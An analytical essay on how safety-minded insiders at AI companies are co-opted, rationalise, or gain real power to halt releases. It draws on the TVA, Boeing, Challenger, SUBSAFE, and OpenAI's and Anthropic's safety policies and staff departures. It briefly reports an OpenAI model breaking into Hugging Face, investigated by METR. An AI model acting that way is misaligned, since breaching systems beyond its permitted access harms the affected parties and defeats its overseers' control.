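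SB 53's quarterly reports should reach directors sooner than that, but a quarter is still a long time in AI development. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after its first warning about the model. If directors first learn of a complaint about a release from the next quarterly report, customers may already have been using the model for two months. Directors who have received the report can't claim that nobody told them, and those who expect to answer in court for what they were told have a reason to ask for serious complaints as they arrive.

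## How do organisations absorb their internal critics?

Besides giving a critic a channel for dissent, an organisation can give her a different job, such as a seat on a committee or a safety team to run, where she may be less of a threat than she was outside. The sociologist Philip Selznick called this *co-optation* in *TVA and the Grass Roots*, his 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. He defined it as absorbing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence". Leaders who do this may sincerely want the critic's advice and still end up with a quieter critic and the same policy.

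### The farmers and the colleges

Congress created the TVA in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region covering parts of seven southern states. Many people there distrusted a large federal agency, so its leaders promised to work through local institutions. Selznick, who studied the agency in the early 1940s, found two very different arrangements behind this promise.

Farmers joined county associations that helped test and distribute the Tennessee Valley Authority's fertiliser. They did some of the work and shared responsibility for the results, but had little influence over policy. Philip Selznick called this *formal co-optation*, in which an organisation shares the appearance and burdens of power but keeps the power itself. He thought organisations did it mainly when they needed the public to accept them.

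The TVA gave the region's agricultural colleges real power by handing them most of its farm programme. The colleges ran the advisory services farmers relied on, and their allies in the American Farm Bureau Federation, a farmers' lobby, had influence in Congress. Selznick called this sharing of power *informal co-optation*, because an agency that lets an outside group shape its policy has good reason not to advertise it.

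The colleges then changed the TVA. The agency had planned early on to buy wide strips of land around the new reservoirs and keep them in public ownership. Its agricultural staff, who shared the colleges' views, opposed this, and the TVA bought much less. It also took the colleges' side against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor tenant farmers. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the TVA's history, puts more emphasis on political conflict and "ruthless domination", so some of what Selznick attributed to co-optation may instead have come from one side defeating the other.

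If Selznick was right, the colleges gained influence because they already had power before the TVA brought them in. AI safety researchers also have some power, because their skills are scarce and they can leave for a competitor. A critic whom a company appoints mainly to reassure regulators is closer to the farmers' position. It might be possible to tell which kind of appointment a critic has from the company's decisions over a few years, but not from her title.

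### How a safety post becomes weaker

Managers can choose who fills a safety post, as OpenAI's leadership does with its Safety Advisory Group. But companies don't always look for people who will agree with them. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes Meta, Google and Twitter hiring idealistic workers to build safeguards into their products. Managers can still select for agreement later, when they decide whom to promote or reappoint. A manager who disagreed with all five objections an adviser raised last year may honestly conclude that she has poor judgement.

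Organisations can also consult their internal critics late, as product teams at technology companies often did with ethics staff. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a team that is behind schedule will naturally postpone any meeting that could delay it further.

Management usually controls the insider's budget and much of her information. Homeland Security kept its civil rights office but cut the staff so far that it could investigate few complaints. Control over information is harder to observe from outside, but a dispute at OpenAI shows the risk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, said the company told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute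 over AI risks* (2026)). OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, the company decides what counts as sensitive, and an employee who misjudges its rules can lose her job.

A company can also make a subtler change by redefining what it means to do the job well. Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that security was inadequate. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). If a company judges its safety staff by whether launches go smoothly, a team that clears nine safe models on schedule and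 delays one dangerous model is marked down for the delay.

### When procedures replace results

Lauren Edelman, another sociologist, studied how employers responded to American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but was vague about what an employer had to do to comply. Many employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Edelman called these *symbolic structures*, because they show attention to the law whether or not they change who gets hired or promoted.

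In a 1993 study by Edelman and two colleagues, people who handled complaints inside companies tended to treat an allegation of discrimination as a personality clash or a case of poor management. They could often solve the employee's immediate problem without anyone having to decide whether the company had discriminated. Edelman and other colleagues later examined about 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated internal complaint procedures as evidence that an employer had complied with the law, often without asking whether the procedures worked.

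California's SB 53 carries a similar risk, because a company could comply by publishing and following a safety framework that demands very little.

But symbolic structures sometimes have an effect. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to see which diversity measures increased the share of women and Black people in management. Diversity training did little, while workplaces that made a person or committee responsible for progress did better. Those employers may have cared more about diversity to begin with, but the result suggests that a post created partly for show can still have an effect if its holder is held accountable for an outcome.

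### Boeing's authorised representatives

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new airliners, lets some manufacturers' employees do part of this work on its behalf. At Boeing these employees, called *authorised representatives*, are supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but Boeing pays them and, under a system the FAA introduced in 2005, also selects them. They helped to certify the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Two of the planes crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

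Boeing surveyed its representatives and their colleagues in the programme in November 2016, during the MAX's certification. A whistleblower gave the results to Congress, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes them. More than 520 people took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 80% of those said it had happened more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of being both the FAA's representative and Boeing's expert.

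When the committee asked Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, about the 39%, he emphasised that 97% of employees in the survey understood the process for reporting undue pressure. But 29% of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure, according to a letter from DeFazio and Larsen, the two congressmen who led the investigation. Training does little for employees who already understand the reporting process but are afraid to use it.

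Boeing had also promised to protect the programme's independence. In a settlement with the FAA that took effect in January 2016, it agreed that the programme's two most senior people would "not advocate" for the company. The survey ten months later found that pressure was still common, though without an earlier survey we can't tell whether it was falling. The FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020 (Claims Journal (2020)).

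A representative who feels pressure may resist it, so the survey does not show how many bad decisions resulted. The committee provides more direct evidence. It found that representatives raised important safety problems inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. In the four-step test, these employees learned of a risk and spoke up, but only to the company whose plane they were checking. The committee thought that telling the FAA might have prevented the crashes. Its Democratic staff wrote the report without their Republican colleagues, but much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own documents.

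Giving all the work back to the FAA might not have solved the problem. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found that senior FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in ways that helped Boeing's business.

Similar pressure affected people at Boeing with no certification role. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, asked the head of the 737 programme to stop the production line because exhausted employees were cutting corners. The programme head replied, agreeing that quality came first and schedule second. When they met five weeks later, Pierson pointed out that the military would stop in that situation, and by his account the programme head answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Production kept speeding up, and Pierson retired early that August. The committee had no evidence that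 the production problems he identified contributed to either crash, so his case shows how Boeing treated a warning but does not prove that heeding it would have saved anyone.

### OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Both men left within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team (Fortune, 2024). Fortune later reported that the team had never received the promised computing power and that management had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

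The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it did not cover computing power that OpenAI acquired later. As a hypothetical example, suppose OpenAI used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use every year, for a total of 4,000 units over four years. Even if the team had received 20 units every year, it would have had 80, or 2% of the total.

OpenAI later closed two more teams. The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for human-level AI, closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The Mission Alignment team, created in September 2024 to promote OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting all of humanity, lasted until early 2026. OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.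 Achiam no longer had a team, and he left within months.

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. He also wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn", as quoted in Fast Feed's copy of Wired's report.

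A few weeks later the Financial Times published a disputed report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team. The newspaper and the company largely agree on the new arrangement. Separate leaders now handle hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, and OpenAI told Constantin that they all report to Jain. The two disagree about whether this is still a team, but that matters less to an insider trying to stop a release than whether somebody sees all the risks together and can take them to the person who decides. Jain presumably sees them all, but she reports to Glaese, who is also responsible for research.

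### Did OpenAI move the work or end it?

OpenAI says it moved the work. Greg Brockman, its president, described the July changes as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", as quoted in Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. This is a serious argument, because a safety researcher who works with the people training a model can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix. An independent team that sees the model a week before launch has fewer ways to help, although it is freer to object.

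Critics quoted by The Next Web reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. The research on banks partly supports them, because a risk officer's reporting line seemed to matter there too. The events of the following months support OpenAI. It slowed Astra in August and, with Jain running safety systems, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The Hugging Face break-in probably had a lot to do with both decisions, but the merger evidently did not make caution impossible.

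OpenAI made Superalignment a specific promise of resources and reportedly broke it, so calling the team's closure a transfer of work leaves out an important part of what happened. Mission Alignment had only seven employees and no known power over releases, so its closure probably mattered less. For Preparedness, OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many people and how much computing power the work had before and after July.

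The people doing the work have changed, even if the work continues. By August 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI had recently lost Heidecke, Achiam, Chloé Bakalar (its head of ethics) and Sandhini Agarwal (who had previously led safety teams). Bakalar had stayed less than a year. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned that autumn after three and a half years. He described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company" (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)).

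Some of this turnover had little to do with safety. OpenAI had grown quickly, so most of its staff were new, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that it lost several commercial executives that summer, including its head of revenue. But the losses among safety staff had begun earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI were left in August 2024. He described those who left as "individually giving up". His count is a critic's estimate, and it isn't always clear who works on safety, but even half that loss would be large.

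The effect of departures on a company's decisions depends on who leaves. In a hypothetical team of 30, 10 members would object to a risky release. If 14 members leave at random, about 5 of the remaining 16 would object. If 8 of the 14 who leave are objectors, only 2 of the remaining 16 would. The company could then truthfully report that seven in eight of its safety staff did not object to the release, although nobody on the team had changed their mind.

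## How do insiders come to justify decisions they once opposed?

People who stay in an organisation sometimes change their minds. They may have learned something, or they may have adopted a *rationalisation*, a justification they accept because it permits a choice, not because the evidence led them to it. An insider can't easily tell which has happened, because a rationalisation feels like a reason to the person who holds it.

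### The effectiveness trap

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, while American involvement in Vietnam grew into a major war. He and several colleagues doubted the policy. After leaving, he wrote *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) to try to explain why the doubters had made so little difference.

Officials in Washington prized what they called effectiveness, a mixture of training, style and connections that made others listen. A colleague could damage a man's career by whispering that he was beginning to lose his effectiveness. To protect it, an official gave way on one question to keep his influence over the next. Each concession could be sensible on its own, but another question always followed, so he always had a reason to keep quiet. The same reasoning discouraged him from resigning, since he would lose any chance, however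 small, of preventing something bad.

Thomson also described what he called the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and asked him to speak from time to time as the war escalated. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good about having fought for what was right, and the others about having listened. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

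Ball disliked this account. He wrote in his memoirs that he had meant every word, and that Johnson called him a devil's advocate so that outsiders who heard of his dissent would not take it for a split in the government. Both men may be right, since Ball's colleagues could have discounted his sincere objections as a performance, as Nemeth's experiments on assigned dissent suggest. Thomson conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier.

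The White House also used its doubters for public relations, because they were good at calming other doubters. One of Thomson's colleagues spent three quarters of his working days answering critics' letters and meeting delegations of Quakers and clergymen. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. A safety researcher whose company often sends her to reassure journalists and officials is in a similar position, since she keeps rehearsing the case for a policy she doubts.

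This is one participant's memoir, and he is fairly kind to himself in explaining his silence. It is better evidence of how the trap works than of how common it is.

### How a role changes a judgement

Thomson's officials often knew that they were holding back. Experiments suggest that a role can also change what a person believes, without her noticing.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which pairs of students negotiated over a lawsuit by an injured motorcyclist seeking $100,000 from a driver. The researchers assigned the two sides at random, gave both the same documents and asked each student to predict what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. Students playing the motorcyclist still predicted about $18,600 more than those playing the driver, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle.

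Other pairs read the documents before they learned which side they were on. Their predictions differed by only about $6,900, and 6% of the pairs failed to settle. Most of the bias therefore seems to arise during reading, when people give more weight to facts that help their own side. Insiders may be prone to the same bias when they read a test report, because they already know which company they work for.

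Warning students about the bias did not reduce it, but asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case did. In that experiment, the gap fell from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

Auditors are more like safety officers than litigants are, because auditors are supposed to be neutral. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010) that just being affiliated with an interested party biased people's judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described an experiment of this kind in the Harvard Business Review in 2002. Participants read the same information about a company for sale and played the buyer, the seller or an auditor working for one of them. The researchers then asked them to estimate the company's value privately, and paid them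 for coming close to the view of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates about 30% higher than the buyers' auditors.

The gap persisted even when honesty paid better, so Moore and colleagues concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments and weren't only pleasing their clients. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) called this process moral seduction, and used it to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

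These were short exercises with small stakes. A safety-minded insider has strong convictions of her own, which may help her resist pressure better than a newly assigned role helps a student. But she is also under more pressure, because she has years of friendships at the company, a salary and often shares.

### When small deviations become normal

Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand, who study organisations, described in 2003 how ordinary employees come to take part in corruption. They listed eight ways that people rationalise it. People say that the act is legal, that they had no choice, that nobody was really hurt, or that the victim deserved it. They may also point to others who behave worse, appeal to a higher loyalty, set their good deeds against the bad one, or think about something more pleasant. Newcomers often start with a small act that they can excuse, and the excuse makes the next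 act easier.

Most decisions about AI releases are nothing like corruption, and an excuse on this list can be true. For example, a rival may really behave worse. The list is useful mainly for helping an insider recognize the arguments that come to mind most easily when she wants to justify a decision.

People's standards can also drift without their making excuses. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that rubber rings were supposed to seal.

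NASA's engineers had known for years that the rings were not behaving as designed. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas burned away 0.053 inches of one ring. The design allowed for no such damage, but tests indicated that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal, so the engineers judged the damage acceptable. When rings were damaged again, they compared the new damage with what they had already accepted. Seven of the nine flights in 1985 had damaged rings or escaping gas, and all of them came home safely.

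On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because cold might stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete. A senior Thiokol manager then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its objection.

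Vaughan called this history the *normalisation of deviance*. She argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it. If she is right, hiring conscientious people would not have prevented the disaster, which makes her account more worrying for AI companies than a story about reckless managers. But her account can be taken too far, because some of the engineers did see the danger, and the people who overruled them were clearly under schedule pressure.

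### Five arguments inside AI companies

People at AI companies commonly use five arguments to justify work they have doubts about. All can be sound, but they depend on premises an insider can check.

One justification is that someone worse would do it. Insiders reason that a less careful rival will soon release a similar model and that their company's release will replace it, so going ahead makes the world safer. The premise about replacement is easy to overlook. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company's model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and the rival's has a 5% chance. If the company's model replaces the rival's, the risk falls from 5% to 2%. If both come out and the risks are independent, the risk rises to 6.9%. The argument also fails if the rival would have waited, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026, or if the company's release makes the rival hurry.

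*Safety work needs frontier models.* The argument is that some dangers appear only in the most capable systems, researchers can't study those systems unless someone builds them, and the research will do more good than the extra capability does harm. This may justify training a model and studying it in isolation, but it does not justify selling it. The case weakens if outside evaluators can do the same research with the access they already have, or if the company doesn't give its researchers the computing power they need.

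*Influence must be saved for a bigger decision.* This is Thomson's trap, although saving influence is sometimes right. Suppose an insider has a 10% chance of stopping today's release by objecting, but objecting would cut her chance of winning a later dispute, which matters three times as much, from 40% to 20%. If stopping today's release is worth 1 unit, staying silent loses her 0.1 units of expected benefit today and preserves 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 units for later. But this assumes that the later dispute is certain to happen and that she will speak up when it does. If the chance of both is less than one in six, she should object now. An insider who has already stayed silent through several important decisions to save her influence has good evidence that, in her case, this chance is low.

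*This model is not yet the dangerous one.* The insider argues that the model is below the level at which it could do catastrophic harm, that the company will recognise when a model reaches that level, and that it will still be able to stop then. This argument will be correct for every model until the first dangerous one, so its having been correct before is little evidence that it is correct about the next model. It is strongest when tests show that the model is well below the dangerous level, and weakest when the company mainly compares each model with the last. If every model were 20% riskier than its predecessor, no single step would look alarming, but after ten steps the risk would be about six times as high. OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, which is evidence against the premise that a company will recognise the danger in time.

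*Commercial success pays for safety.* The argument is that revenue funds safety research nobody else would fund, and that this research does more good than the company's faster progress does harm. If the company spends 5% of a release's $1 billion revenue on safety, it has $950 million left for everything else, including more capable models. The argument is sound if the research is unusually valuable, or if the company would have built those models anyway. An insider should abandon it if revenue grows for several years and the safety budget does not.

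Someone who switches to another of these arguments whenever a premise fails has probably already decided. If she first says the model is safe and then, after tests suggest otherwise, says a rival would release it anyway, the tests did not affect her decision.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced a promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that many people, including some of the company's own staff, had treated as binding.

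| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | To carry out the company's own safety plans, and to recommend stricter measures for the whole industry |
| If safeguards are not ready | Use interim measures, restrict the model or pause training | No general promise to pause |
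| If competitors are less careful | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards, but would admit the overall risk and press the US government to act | Anthropic does not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own |
| Who approves | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if an argument about competitors plays a major role |

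Version 3.0 still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation has arisen.

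Anthropic's main reason was that if it stopped alone, less careful competitors would set the pace. It also said its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It added that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to implement some of the security measures later models would need. Jared Kaplan, the officer responsible for the policy, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported.

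Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave another reason for it. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a very costly pause, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements. If he is right, the promise to pause was making it harder for the company to be honest about risk. But any rule strong enough to stop a company will create some of this pressure, because stopping is costly.

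Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had earlier insisted that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Mowshowitz expects competition to become an almost universal excuse for going ahead.

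Not all the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and should never have existed, but that the company should still answer for breaking it. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that they at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not have kept, and they valued the new risk reports. They still worried that Anthropic was more likely to deploy an unacceptably risky model, and that other companies would weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

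For Karnofsky himself, the argument about competitors looks more like a reason than a rationalisation. He had helped design such policies in 2023, before he worked at Anthropic, and the public proposal from that time already included an exception for less careful rivals. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky had described the policy as a weaker commitment than other employees had. However, Karnofsky is not a neutral judge, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

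Anthropic's own history is less reassuring. Williams and Freund show how the exception for competitors grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version covered any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Around that release, Garrison Lovely reported in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025) that the company also appeared to have abandoned an early promise about defining the next level of safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

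All of these changes may have been defensible, but most of them made it easier to continue. Competition can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic already knew about it in 2023. Since then, Anthropic had learned that its tests were ambiguous and governments were slow, which are better reasons to change a policy.

People are also poor judges of rules that restrict them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Conflicts of Interest* describes research by George Loewenstein and his colleagues in which physicians showed motivated bias when they judged conflict-of-interest rules for physicians. Financial planners showed a similar but stronger bias about rules for their own profession. This bias could matter at Anthropic, where the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's policy and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

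Anthropic's later conduct counts against the most cynical prediction. It restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 and has since paused the general release of new advanced models, even though its old promise no longer required it to. Mowshowitz had written that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Whether this pause qualifies depends on how long it lasts and how much revenue the company gives up. Anthropic has also kept revising the policy, and reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July.

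### An insider examines himself

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, much of it studying the risk that AI could escape human control. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic design the character of its models. Before he started work there, he described how the move might corrupt his judgement in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

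He thought there was at least a 10% chance that this technology would destroy humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He thought the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that somebody else would build it anyway. He also thought Anthropic did more good than harm in expectation, partly because it could publish evidence of danger and support regulation. But he was wary of counting on the company to do such things when they would seriously hurt its business.

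He named several ways the job could distort his views, including colleagues who mostly agree with each other, informal pressure about what he writes, and shares in the company. He negotiated the right to publish on AI without approval, except about his work for Anthropic, and wrote that losing this freedom in practice would be a strong reason to leave. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave.

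A reader asked Carlsmith why he would accept shares at all, since he might one day have to give advice that made them worthless. He agreed the conflict was real, but decided to accept them for now, because of what he could donate and the security they would give him and his family, and to reconsider later. Another Anthropic employee said the value of his shares had almost no effect on his judgement, and that he didn't notice it when he argued for commercially costly measures. The experiments on auditors give us reason to doubt this kind of evidence, because those participants would presumably have said the same. He may still be right that friends and status affect him more than money does.

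Carlsmith's essay makes him easier to check, because anyone can compare what he says in 2027 with what he wrote in 2025. It is less useful for predicting when he would oppose the company. He thought Anthropic might at some point have to drop out of the race to do the right thing, and wished he were more confident that it would. Commenters asked what conditions would call for that, but the essay does not list any. His plan to reconsider the shares later also means that he will make that decision after spending longer at the company.

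### How to tell a reason from a rationalisation

An insider can write down her limits before she needs them, such as opposing any release that does worse than its predecessor on a particular test of deception. If she later supports such a release, she has to explain what changed. The limit should be specific enough that a colleague could tell whether the company had crossed it. Karnofsky has written a private document about when Anthropic should pause on its own. The document may help him, but outsiders can't hold him to it because they can't read it.

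Limits can also be wrong. Karnofsky's objection to binding promises is that nobody in 2023 knew enough to choose good ones, and a person who sticks to a bad limit may do harm just to be consistent.

She can also choose an outside judge with no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships there, and agree in advance to show that person her reasoning. Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers of its risk reports include both conditions, but version 3.0 made outside review compulsory only for reports that cover extremely capable models and leave out important information. Outside review is harder for an individual because much of her evidence is confidential, so the judge may know too little to disagree with her. She may also choose somebody who tends to agree.

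Finally, she can ask whether her argument could ever have led her to oppose a release. If she supports a release because the tests look good, bad results should change her mind. If she supports it because a competitor is close behind, she should be able to say how far behind the competitor would have to be for her to oppose it. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead passes this test in principle. The promise would mean more if the company said how many months count as a lead, because with several strong rivals it could almost always conclude that it does not have one. Writing down the best case against her own position may also help, as it helped the students in the lawsuit experiments.

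All of these tests will sometimes give false positives, flagging an honest change of mind as rationalisation. Suppose 100 insiders come to agree with their employer, half for good reasons and half by rationalising. A test that catches 80% of the rationalisers and wrongly flags 30% of the others would flag 55 people, 15 of them wrongly. People can also rationalise caution, since a safety researcher's standing depends partly on there being a danger to study.

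So a failed test is a reason to look again at the evidence, not proof of bad faith. A change of view that suits the employer needs better evidence than one that doesn't. Paul Christiano's estimate of the risk over the coming year rose after he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, which is hard to explain as a convenient belief. A change that does suit the employer is more credible if the insider makes it before any particular release depends on it. Anthropic's models had not clearly reached the higher thresholds when it dropped its promise to pause, but it narrowed its security standard only eight days before a launch.

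## Which arrangements give an insider real power to stop something?

An insider who has written down her limits still needs the power to enforce them. The US Navy has given safety staff that kind of power over its submarines since 1963. NASA has tried several times to do the same for spacecraft, with less success.

### How the Navy certifies a submarine

The USS Thresher, then the Navy's most advanced nuclear submarine, sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. A failed pipe joint probably flooded the engine room. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) reports that during the submarine's last maintenance, a shipyard inspected 145 of its roughly 3,000 joints of this type, on the understanding that the inspections must not delay the ship. Of the joints inspected, 14% were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were,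 but the Thresher still went to sea.

Within two months the Navy created a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE. It now divides responsibility among three offices. The programme manager handles cost and schedule, the technical authority sets the safety standards and decides on exceptions, and a safety and quality assurance office audits the work. When the programme manager asks a senior officer to certify a submarine for sea trials, the other two offices must be present and agree. Any of the three can stop the process until the problem is resolved.

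The programme manager must also choose from designs the technical authority has approved, as Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, explains in *Engineering a Safer World*. This should rule out a cheap but unsafe design long before anyone argues about a launch date.

Whoever wants a submarine to sail has to prove that it is safe. Certification requires what the Navy calls *objective quality evidence*, a record of a test, measurement or observation that someone else can verify. Without that record, the Navy won't certify a weld, even if it is sound. On the Thresher, about 2,855 uninspected joints had passed as acceptable because nobody had shown that they were bad.

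SUBSAFE covers only flooding and a submarine's ability to recover from it. The Navy handles fire, weapons and reactor safety separately. Leveson thinks this narrow focus makes the strict rules easier to accept.

### Did SUBSAFE save submarines?

By Sullivan's count, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years; Leveson counts 15. After 1963 it lost only the USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and had not been certified by SUBSAFE. The Day's *'Every day, we work to make sure that it does not happen again'* (2013) reported that fifty years after the Thresher sank, the Navy had never lost a certified submarine.

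At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 16 more submarines in those fifty years, but that rate includes primitive early submarines and the strains of two world wars. Between 1946 and 1962 the Navy lost only two. At that rate we would expect about six losses in fifty years, and the chance of one or none would be about 2%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but improvements in submarines and navigation over the same decades could explain the difference, as could SUBSAFE. The two post-war losses followed a battery explosion and a collision, which aren't the kinds of accident SUBSAFE mainly addresses.

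The Scorpion case shows that a sufficiently senior officer could exempt a ship from SUBSAFE's rules. To get the submarine back to sea quickly during the Cold War, the head of the Navy allowed a shortened overhaul and postponed the SUBSAFE inspections. The submarine's later loss is weaker evidence for SUBSAFE than it seems. *Engineering a Safer World* reports that one of its own torpedoes most likely exploded, and Sullivan testified that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss.

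The record also can't show that all three offices are necessary. The safety office became independent only in September 1985, after 22 years in which the Navy had lost no certified submarine. By then the programme had weakened, though no one had decided to weaken it. Reviews at about that time found that past success had made people complacent and that they were starting to treat standards as goals. The Navy then began auditing its shipyards and headquarters every two years, as well as individual ships.

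### Why NASA's safety staff were silent

When the space shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit a wing. The shuttle broke apart on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing seven astronauts. NASA had safety staff on the teams that discussed the foam during the flight, but they were "largely silent", according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

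The Board blamed the organisation more than the staff. The shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's space centres, so it paid for the people who checked it. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center advised the programme on safety and also ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so he was reviewing his own work. Safety staff could not do their own detailed analyses, and the people they faced in meetings nearly always knew more than they did.

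Managers also required engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger, when they should have required proof that it was safe. They refused to request the images of the damaged wing that engineers wanted, which could have shown the danger. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 listed hazards that could destroy a shuttle and kill its crew, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

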